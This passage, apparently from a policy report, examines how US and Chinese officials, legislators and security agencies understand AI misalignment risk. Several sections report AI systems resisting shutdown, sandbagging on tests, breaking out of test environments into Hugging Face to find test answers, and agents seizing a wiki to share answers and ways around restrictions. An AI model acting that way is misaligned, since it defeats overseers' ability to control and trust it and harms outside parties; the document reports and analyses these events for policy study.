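The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but the government has still restricted releases. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes a "secret, de facto licensing system" that developed over a few months. According to the centre, a liberal think tank that wants Washington and Beijing to discuss pacing, the government applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and took them off the market for weeks. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. In September the government had still not published the "voluntary framework" that the June order called for, and plaintiffs were suing to make it do so.

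The think tank opposes the administration's policy, but others describe something similar. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, mentions a temporary government ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a proposal to require approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

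Taking a leading American product off the market could weaken the country's position in the race, so it is good evidence that officials were afraid of something. Most of the details suggest they feared misuse. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they can address a dangerous recipient but not a system that misbehaves in its developer's own data centre. The government also worried about what hostile users might do with Mythos's skill at finding software flaws. Trump said that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, blaming the company.

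The treatment of Chinese models fits neither explanation well. The Center for American Progress reports that the framework exempts Chinese models that anyone can download. Criminals can use these models without any company watching, and there is no reason to think they are better aligned than American ones. The exemption came after American technology companies objected to restrictions, so commercial pressure is a more likely explanation than any theory of risk. Officials may also have wanted to punish Anthropic, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared a "supply chain risk" after the Pentagon dispute, but that can't explain why OpenAI had to limit a release too.

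The unpublished framework could contain tests for deception or resistance to shutdown. If it does, the administration takes misalignment more seriously than its published order suggests.

### Trump from "hoax" to "guardrails"

In February 2024, before he returned to office, Trump told Fox Business that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there. But his example, a fake video in which he appeared to endorse a product, was of misuse rather than misalignment.

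On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for pacing, Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes another post, in which he ridiculed the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He compared these fears to warnings about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he called Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was recording a podcast, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

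Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to suspect them, but it is a better reason to believe them, since people seldom ask for rules that would ruin them unless they are worried. His other argument was that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. This gives him a motive to play down the danger, whatever he thinks of it, so the posts are weak evidence of his private opinion.

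Taken at face value, Trump's posts put him at the far end of discounted risk. But they dismiss an army of robots, whereas Amodei had warned two days earlier of a swarm of software agents. Trump may have rejected the danger shown in films without ever having considered the real one, which would put him closer to unrecognised risk than his posts suggest.

On 29 September Trump signed a document that assumes misalignment is a real risk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the terms he agreed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's president. The companies should monitor the "alignment" of their models as well as their capabilities, and make sure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work, and a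 committee of independent directors should receive the reports. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently admitted that their models had accessed off-limits systems during testing.

The accord required almost nothing of the government. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already did, or had already promised, some of the measures. The White House meeting, held five weeks before the midterm elections, was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Huang signed although he thinks the risks are exaggerated, so a signature shows little about what the signatory believes. Trump said on the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology and that there was no second place in the race with China.

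Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks announced the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord "a start".

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to oversee AI, called the Super Intelligence Force. (He had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that the task force had agreed with the six companies by early December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board review. The pledges remain voluntary,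 and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, and the accord resembles the way listed companies check their accounts. It could catch a company that ignores its own safety rules. But nobody yet has an agreed standard for judging whether a model is aligned, as accountants have for balance sheets, and the accord leaves each company to write its own.

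Trump's language softened further after the elections. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Ten days later he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that his government had just moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

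Trump no longer called the danger a hoax in these remarks, and he may have changed his mind a little. But his government still used compulsion mainly against Chinese competition and AI-assisted hacking, and relied on promises to deal with misalignment, as one would expect of a state that discounts the risk. Other senior officials give a different reason for not slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for instance, said in September that America can't pause because China won't. He could hold that view whether he discounts the risk or accepts it.

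### Congress

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 warning about humanity's survival back to him and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". This is a clear example of unrecognised risk, because Blumenthal took a warning about survival for a more familiar one about jobs.

In September 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to a government testing programme. The bill's definition of loss of control is broad, but it includes a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend or subverts attempts to shut it down. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

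Other members have raised misalignment in hearings. In June 2025 a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that every country would have to contend with. Her colleague Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill requiring AGI to be aligned with human values.

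Some members of Congress understand the technology and still worry more about things other than misalignment. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, told the Associated Press that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the main dangers would not come from "evil robots with red lasers". He nevertheless introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's provisions, which include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. A legislator could support all of these without having misalignment in mind, because a terrorist using a chatbot could also cause a catastrophe.

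The same is true of a "kill switch" bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This power would be useful against a hijacked model as well as a misaligned one, but only if the company can still switch the model off.

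By December, members had put forward three larger proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compare. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
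| Approach to releases | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Regulator may set them |

A licence to release a model, which MONITOR would require, could be meant to guard against hackers or against misalignment. The SAFE AI draft is clearly meant to address misalignment. Its evaluators would test models before a company uses them internally, when there are no outside customers to misuse them. Developers would be liable for "unintended actions" that their models take against other people. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A legislator who feared only criminals and spies would have little use for most of these clauses.

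They are still a small group. Maloy is the draft's only Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Congress has passed none of the three proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Congress is slow at most things, and Trump, who can veto a bill, opposed regulation, so the delay doesn't prove indifference. Members' priorities are clearer from the week of the SAFE AI draft, when their angriest AI hearings were about whether Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China.

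### What policymakers say in private

Bills and hearings show what the most interested members of Congress think. The views of other members and their staff are harder to assess. Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang surveyed US city and county officials in 2022 and 2023, and found that they expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI. But local officials have no say in a race with China, and the survey is old for this subject.

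The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, describes its meetings with federal policymakers in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI reports often meeting people in Washington who think the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry told MIRI that regulation would fix the problem. An unnamed policy adviser said in June 2025 that Congress generally didn't believe the companies when they said they were building superintelligence, though there were important exceptions.

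Someone who thinks this way has heard of the danger but assumes that the engineers are dealing with it. This is a form of discounted risk, and it lets a legislator support the race without feeling reckless. It would also explain why so many American politicians talk about winning without asking whether the winner could control the AI it had built.

MIRI's account is an impression from an unstated number of meetings. MIRI is an advocacy group that exists to warn governments, so it has an interest in reporting that they haven't understood. Its account could also overstate how well policymakers understand the risk, since those who agree to meet MIRI probably follow AI more closely than their colleagues do. The account dates from August 2025, almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face gave anyone who trusted the companies' controls a good reason to reconsider.

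## What does China's leadership believe?

China's official documents describe misalignment, which Trump's order of June 2026 left out. The newest one mentions models that refused to shut down and others that hid their abilities from testers. But these documents aren't binding, and China's top leaders have said little in public about the danger beyond a few sentences in speeches.

### *Anquan* and *shikong*

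The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who talks about AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that deceives its developers, a spy who steals the model, or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. Translators have to pick one English word. The official English title of China's main document on the subject is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, translates the word as "security". The latest version of the framework lists foreign countries cutting off China's supply of chips and software among its *anquan* risks.

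The usual Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong*. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) in Beijing, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary, written by a scholar of military law, proposed that an AI system is out of control if it doesn't operate according to the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is close to misalignment, though it would also cover an ordinary malfunction. The second is close to what Western researchers usually mean by loss of control.

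The glossary also borrows two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds and equips the group and helps plan its operations. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, a company that trains and runs a swarm of AI agents has overall control of them. If the agents attack a website without being told to, the company did not have effective control of that attack. Chinese and American officials could therefore agree that AI must stay "under human control" but have very different standards in mind.

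### The frameworks of 2024 and 2025

The framework comes from TC260, a committee that writes technical standards for cybersecurity. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. TC260 has published a version each September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week.

The first version treated loss of control as a future ethical risk, in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. The corresponding duties were general. Developers, service providers and users should all "assume their respective responsibilities for AI safety", according to the English text reproduced by SESEC (2025), a European standards office in China.

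Version 2.0, from September 2025, kept the scenario and added a sudden, unexpected leap in AI systems' intelligence as a cause. It still placed the danger in the future and linked it to self-awareness. This resembles a film plot more than laboratory results, so an official who had read only this passage could reasonably regard the problem as science fiction.

The practical parts of version 2.0 were more serious. According to China Daily, the drafters added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. In a commentary on the regulator's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap". The new version recommended that people keep the final say at critical stages, and that systems have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also recommended that developers regularly test whether a model could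 create a risk of losing control.

The same document also used *shikong* to describe misuse. Under the heading of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, it described terrorists learning from a chatbot how to make them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reads the framework as acknowledging both dangers, an AI that escapes its creators and a criminal who uses one to build weapons. This reading is correct, so counting mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese documents will overestimate how often they discuss misalignment.

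### Version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much closer to alignment researchers' concerns. Its preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to foresee and control them. The American lab employees made almost the same point in their open letter seven weeks earlier.

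The new version also explains the causes better. One is training that fails to make a model absorb its safety rules. Another is the pursuit of a task, which may lead a model to break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, or refuse a user's instructions. The new version lists this behaviour, along with false answers, among the defects of models themselves, and treats it as something that already happens. A boxed passage describes industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of others that performed worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested. It adds that some models broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. A separate entry covers agents with a legitimate goal that decide on their own to launch a cyberattack.

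None of this requires self-awareness. The 2026 text still includes the older idea of AI escaping human control altogether, under the risks that AI creates for society. But a Chinese regulator who reads the text would learn what misalignment is and that it has caused incidents outside the laboratory.

The safety duties set out for companies are weaker than the official description of the risks would suggest. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, explains that companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. An official researcher quoted there describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. When asked about gaps in current practice, Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, named missing tests for contaminated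 training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These tests are useful, but they would mainly detect attacks and forbidden answers, and a model that deliberately hides its abilities could pass all three.

Companies also don't have to follow the framework, according to the legal scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. In China, companies can take that as a strong hint to comply. The framework's principles, however, make promoting AI innovation the "first priority", followed by preventing risks effectively.

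### Xi Jinping and the Foreign Ministry

In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference, China's biggest AI gathering, for the first time. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his speech there, in which he said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi listed malicious use and human control separately, so by "loss of control" he probably did not mean only misuse by terrorists and hackers.

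The fifth principle of the September framework repeats this passage of the speech almost word for word. Officials in Beijing routinely copy the leader's phrases into their documents, so the speech and the framework are not independent signs of concern. But version 2.0 already contained the words about keeping AI always under human control ten months before Xi used them, so the experts' language had reached the president, or at least his speechwriters.

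This speech is weak evidence of what Xi believes. He was addressing foreign guests and asking for a global framework to govern AI, in which China hopes to play a leading part, so he had good diplomatic reasons to sound responsible whatever his views. The same applies to his remark at the Washington summit in September that AI must stay under human control, and to his call for safety cooperation in November, when he and Trump were again on opposite sides (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

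On 14 September, TC260 published version 3.0, which describes AI models that break into other people's computers. The same day, another arm of the Chinese government, the Foreign Ministry, dismissed the idea of slowing down AI development and accused Americans of "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), an article for an American think tank that studies technological competition. Trump also called the danger a hoax that day.

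The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The ministry was responding to Amodei's plan, which put democratic countries first and would keep advanced chips from China. A government could be very worried about misalignment and still reject that plan. The remark is therefore better evidence of Beijing's view of Amodei than of its view of AI. But it does show that officials will stop talking about shared danger when such talk could help an American rival.

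### Convergence or political control

Some Western observers think that Chinese concerns are converging with those of Western safety researchers. Sheehan and Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, make the most careful case in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They examined whether version 2.0 was written for foreigners, as diplomacy, or for Chinese officials and companies.

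They concluded that the text was aimed mainly at a domestic audience. The regulator released it at a domestic event the week before the UN General Assembly met, and China used the UN meeting to promote a different AI initiative. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had also drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories helped to write version 2.0. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that this version had brought existential risks into policy.

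Sheehan and Singer note that nobody outside the party knows how it ranks the nearly thirty risks in the document, and they judge that China gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks "in both rhetoric and practice". They claim only that Beijing may be starting to add substance to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic.

MIRI's collection of Chinese statements is more hopeful but less convincing. It includes one clear warning from a diplomat, Zhang Jun, who told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button. In several of the other statements, officials call for international cooperation without identifying the danger. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition over AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that everyone ignores, but he could have been thinking of unemployment or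 war rather than misalignment. MIRI also campaigns for a halt, which gives it a motive to find willing partners in Beijing.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press and propaganda system, argued in 2025 that this convergence is largely imagined. His evidence is a set of standards that the internet regulator issued that March. To launch a chatbot legally in China, a company must register it with the regulator, and the chatbot must meet these standards. The developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least once a month. The questions cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first.

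In a set of sample questions, partly produced by a body that helped draft the standards, advocating human rights is classed as a possible threat to state power, and the topic of Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. Colville asked three approved Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave stock praise of government policy and named no programmes. The third named some but also added praise. Ten of the seventeen companies that made safety commitments in December 2024 had contributed to the standards, so Colville thinks they probably understood "safety" in those commitments in much the same way.

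Colville's argument is strong in that it rests on rules companies must obey. It shows that political control is the leadership's first priority, but it doesn't rule out others. Colville also wrote before version 3.0, which includes accounts of models evading shutdown.

The two sides also agree on more than their headlines suggest. Sheehan and Singer accept that control over political content has driven China's binding AI rules and expect this to continue. They add that the party fears AI could escape human control, and therefore its own. The party has spent decades preventing rival centres of power from forming, so it has an obvious reason to dislike an AI that nobody controls. But the same instinct may lead it to confuse an obedient model with a safe one. A chatbot that always gives the approved answer on Taiwan could still cheat on its tests. Version 3.0 uses the language of alignment for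 both obedience and safety. In one entry, poor alignment leaves a model without safety rules it will follow, and in another, false or biased training data harms the alignment of a model's values and may lead it to produce illegal content.

### Evidence that would settle the question

If China made tests for misalignment compulsory, that would be a sign that its leaders worry about the risk, because the tests would be hard to explain as political control. The regulator already decides which chatbots may launch, so it could also require proof that a model does not resist shutdown or hide its abilities during testing. The strongest sign would be a required test for models that companies use only internally, since the public doesn't use those models and so can't be misled by them.

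The Chinese measures described in the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, did not go that far. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, and that new guidelines for AI emergencies mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers an official report on agents, which is mainly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report also proposes limits on agents' autonomy, ways to intervene and eight new standards. As the newsletter's title indicates, the authorities did impose an outright ban on chatbots that act as romantic partners for children.

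The lack of a binding test is only moderate evidence of indifference, because Chinese regulators often start with vague guidance and tighten it over several years. For example, labels for AI-generated content first appeared in a regulation in 2021, but the regulator didn't settle the details until 2025. If China still has no compulsory tests for deception two or three years after version 3.0, the political reading will look much stronger.

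How much China spends on AI safety would also help show what its leaders believe. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that China began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks while investing heavily in AI development. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its self-described counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. An institute with its own testers, computing power and access to unreleased models would require substantial spending, unlike a network that sends scientists to conferences. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expects a new international organisation to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety, which would favour diplomacy over testing.

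The most persuasive evidence that China's leaders worry about misalignment would come if Beijing delayed a leading Chinese model because it had deceived its testers. The government would then be slowing its own progress in the race for the sake of alignment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a staged release of Zhipu's model GLM-5.3 in September 2026. A staged release is a step in this direction, but a company might choose one to keep hackers from misusing the model, as happened with the American restrictions on Mythos. A delay's value as evidence would depend on the reason for it and whether the state insisted on it.

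### Scientists, advisers and leaders

Much of the confusion about what "China" believes comes from quoting scientists as if they spoke for the government. Some of China's leading computer scientists are as worried about AI as anyone in California's AI industry. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both the 2023 call for a pause and the statement on extinction, and told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner like Hinton and Bengio, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which gives them a semi-official platform but no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

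At least one worried scientist has briefed China's leaders on AI. Zheng Nanning spoke to the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, in April 2025. That summer, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference, he warned that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself. The preface to version 3.0 raised the same possibility a year later. Zheng may have told the Politburo about it, but its members didn't necessarily accept everything he said.

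Policy advisers, who stand between the scientists and the leaders, seem less alarmed than the scientists. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that he asked influential members of China's AI policy community to rank a list of risks, including job losses, discrimination and catastrophic risk, by how much each worried them over the coming decade. He ran one version of the exercise in early 2024 and another in early 2026, with about a dozen people who inform government regulation and company policy. He describes it as closer to a focus group than a survey.

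Participants ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven risks in 2024. By 2026 it was second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else, so catastrophic risk came third at best. Participants were not necessarily less afraid of a catastrophe than before, since a risk can fall in a ranking while people worry about it more. Sheehan calls the exercises "very unscientific". Replacing two or three of the dozen participants could change the order, and people in a sensitive political system may not reveal what they think. The second exercise also took place months before AI agents attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026.

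Other evidence also suggests that Chinese officials have become more concerned about job losses. In the summer of 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan complained publicly that driverless taxis were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A robotaxi then hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument spread across Chinese social media. Several influential policy people independently told Sheehan that this episode changed how officials thought about AI and employment. By late 2025 a national plan called for assessments of the risk to jobs, and a national standard explained how to conduct them. A labour arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker simply because AI could now do the job.

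That is how Chinese officials behave when an AI risk begins to worry them, and in this case the worry began with a local dispute about taxis. Job losses can cause street protests, which the party has always feared. Misalignment gives people no similar reason to protest, because a model that cheats on a safety test in a data centre doesn't make anyone in Wuhan poorer.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report by a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape control but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance, on the grounds that it is unlikely to happen soon. This is an almost pure example of discounted risk, although the argument that loss of control is unlikely soon was more defensible in 2025 than it is now.

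The top leaders' views are the hardest to determine. The minister of state security has published an article on AI's dangers, and Xi has used the phrase "loss of control" in a major speech, so the leadership has at least heard the warning. Its decisions suggest that speed has mattered more. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leaders' priorities shifted from controlling AI to catching up. They no longer wanted to leave AI policy mainly to the internet regulator, and had the country's economic planning commission coordinate it. The regulator weakened its rules for generative AI.

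The regulator's experts now recognise misalignment risk, but China's leaders most likely discount it. The leaders may instead take the risk seriously and accept it, but then they would still want the precautions their experts have already written down, such as circuit breakers and regular tests for loss of control. Making these compulsory would barely slow Chinese companies, yet the experts' framework was still voluntary in its September 2026 version.

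## What do intelligence services and armed forces mean when they warn about AI?

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a long article about the governance and dangers of AI. His ministry runs China's foreign intelligence service and its secret police. None of the six risks he lists is an AI system that acts against the people who run it, so the article does not show that this powerful part of the Chinese state shares the lab leaders' fears.

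### Chen Yixin's six risks

The article came out on 13 September in the journal of China's internet regulator, according to 财新网's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints the list of risks in Chinese, in this order.

| Risk | Chen's examples | Who causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours, automated accounts that stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
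| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of how fast AI now finds software flaws | Some countries and organisations |
| Spying and leaks | AI tools that collect data and profile people; Chinese users who give foreign chatbots sensitive information | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless users |
| Technological monopoly | Export controls, blacklists of companies, closed models | Countries that lead in AI, chiefly the United States |
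| Strain on social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, bias, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | Often nobody in particular |
| Warfare | AI for intelligence and targeting in the war on Iran | Foreign armed forces |

Chen treats the two American models as weapons that somebody might use. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either against China.

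Two of the items come close to misalignment. Under spying and leaks, Chen mentions the open-source AI agents, nicknamed "lobsters", that became popular in China in early 2026. He worries that outsiders could remotely take over an agent's permissions, which is loss of control through hacking. Under social governance, he mentions algorithms whose workings nobody can see. Misalignment could go unnoticed in such an algorithm, but Chen's concerns are that it may amplify prejudice and that nobody will know whom to hold responsible for its decisions.

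His remedies are consistent with this. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, new laws and more research on chips and software. The monitoring platform could catch an agent that misbehaves on its own. Chinese-made chips would not help with that problem, but they would help against American export controls.

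Chen seems to have fitted AI into categories that his ministry already used. In April he had published an article on threats to China in general. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists its six categories, all of which have people behind them: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest among great powers. The ministry's public warning about AI in November 2023 was also similar to Chen's new one. Cai, in *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*, reported that it covered data leaks, cyberattacks, data manipulation and effects on the economy and the military. AI improved a great deal between the two warnings, but the ministry mostly updated its examples.

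### The ministry's notices about escaped agents

The ministry's public notices show that it recognises misalignment, although Chen's list alone would suggest otherwise. On 5 August, almost six weeks before the article, it warned the public about AI that "acts on its own initiative". 中国网's *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026) reproduces the notice, which describes how an OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment in July and into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to its test. In a good plain-language description of misalignment, the ministry stressed that no human had instructed the model to attack, and that an AI will evade and dismantle safety rules to complete a task.

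The notice is much weaker on causes and remedies. It blames closed-source models, whose users can't see what is happening inside them. But OpenAI had full access to its own model and the model still got out, so publishing the code would not have been enough. The notice ends with advice to be wary of foreign AI tools, keep identity card numbers out of chatbots and keep state secrets off the internet. These are sensible precautions against spies and fraudsters, but they would not have protected Hugging Face.

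A second notice followed on 17 September, four days after Chen's article. According to 央视新闻's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026), agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German programmers' wiki during tests in May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages there, exchanging test answers and ways around their restrictions. When the site's administrator deleted pages, some agents posted warnings and others made backup copies. The ministry complained that OpenAI had known of the behaviour for weeks without disclosing it. It also gave better advice than in its first notice, telling users to give agents narrow permissions, shut down any agent that exceeds them, and keep the records.

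Both notices embarrass an American company, so the ministry lost nothing by issuing them. A warning about a Chinese model, or a demand that Chinese labs report such behaviour, would be better evidence of concern. Still, whoever wrote the notices understands that an AI system can do harm that nobody ordered. The most likely reason Chen's list omits this danger is that the ministry knows of it but ranks it below the six he chose, which would make this a case of discounted risk. The newest statistics in the list date from June, so another possibility is that Chen's staff drafted it before the attack on Hugging Face.

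### What American and British agencies warn about

Congress requires American intelligence agencies to publish an assessment of worldwide threats every year. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) describes the March 2026 edition as covering the "most direct, serious threats" to the United States, mainly over the following year. AI features prominently among the technological challenges, alongside quantum computing. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) highlights the use of AI in combat and its importance for economic competitiveness. The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment for its focus on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

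A report on the coming year is a poor source for views on more capable future systems. This edition also came out before AI agents attacked outside companies that summer. The next edition will be more informative, because an agency that still describes AI only as something rivals use will be leaving out those attacks.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the most advanced AI could change cyber operations within months rather than years. The members were clearly alarmed, and their concern was much the same as Chen's. Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, although Martin notes that attacks have not risen in proportion. The warning was about attackers and defenders using AI, so an agency could fully agree with it and still believe that AI systems always obey their users.

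Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, went further in October 2025. He first described how people already misuse AI, including terrorists who use it for propaganda and to scout targets, and hostile states that use it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). He then warned of a possible future danger from autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control". The Independent reports that he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" but thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. In the full speech, which Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) carries, he also said that AI may never "mean" us harm, separating the danger from malice as alignment researchers do.

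McCallum did not say what work MI5 had begun or how many people were doing it, so his speech is better evidence that MI5 recognises the risk than that it treats it as a priority. Stronger evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after their release. The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, a few months before the US government renamed its own institute. But the British institute continued to study whether models can copy themselves to other computers, deceive their testers or undermine attempts to control them. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The sum is small by the AI industry's standards, but the government would have had no reason to spend it if it were worried only about terrorists and hackers.

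Britain therefore shows that a security establishment can take misalignment seriously, but it is weaker evidence of how the two main contestants see the risk. Britain has little prospect of winning the race, so its officials can acknowledge a reason to slow down without giving up a lead.

### How armed forces treat unreliable machines

Soldiers have long worried about weapons that do the wrong thing. The Pentagon issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can't carry out an attack as its commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions.

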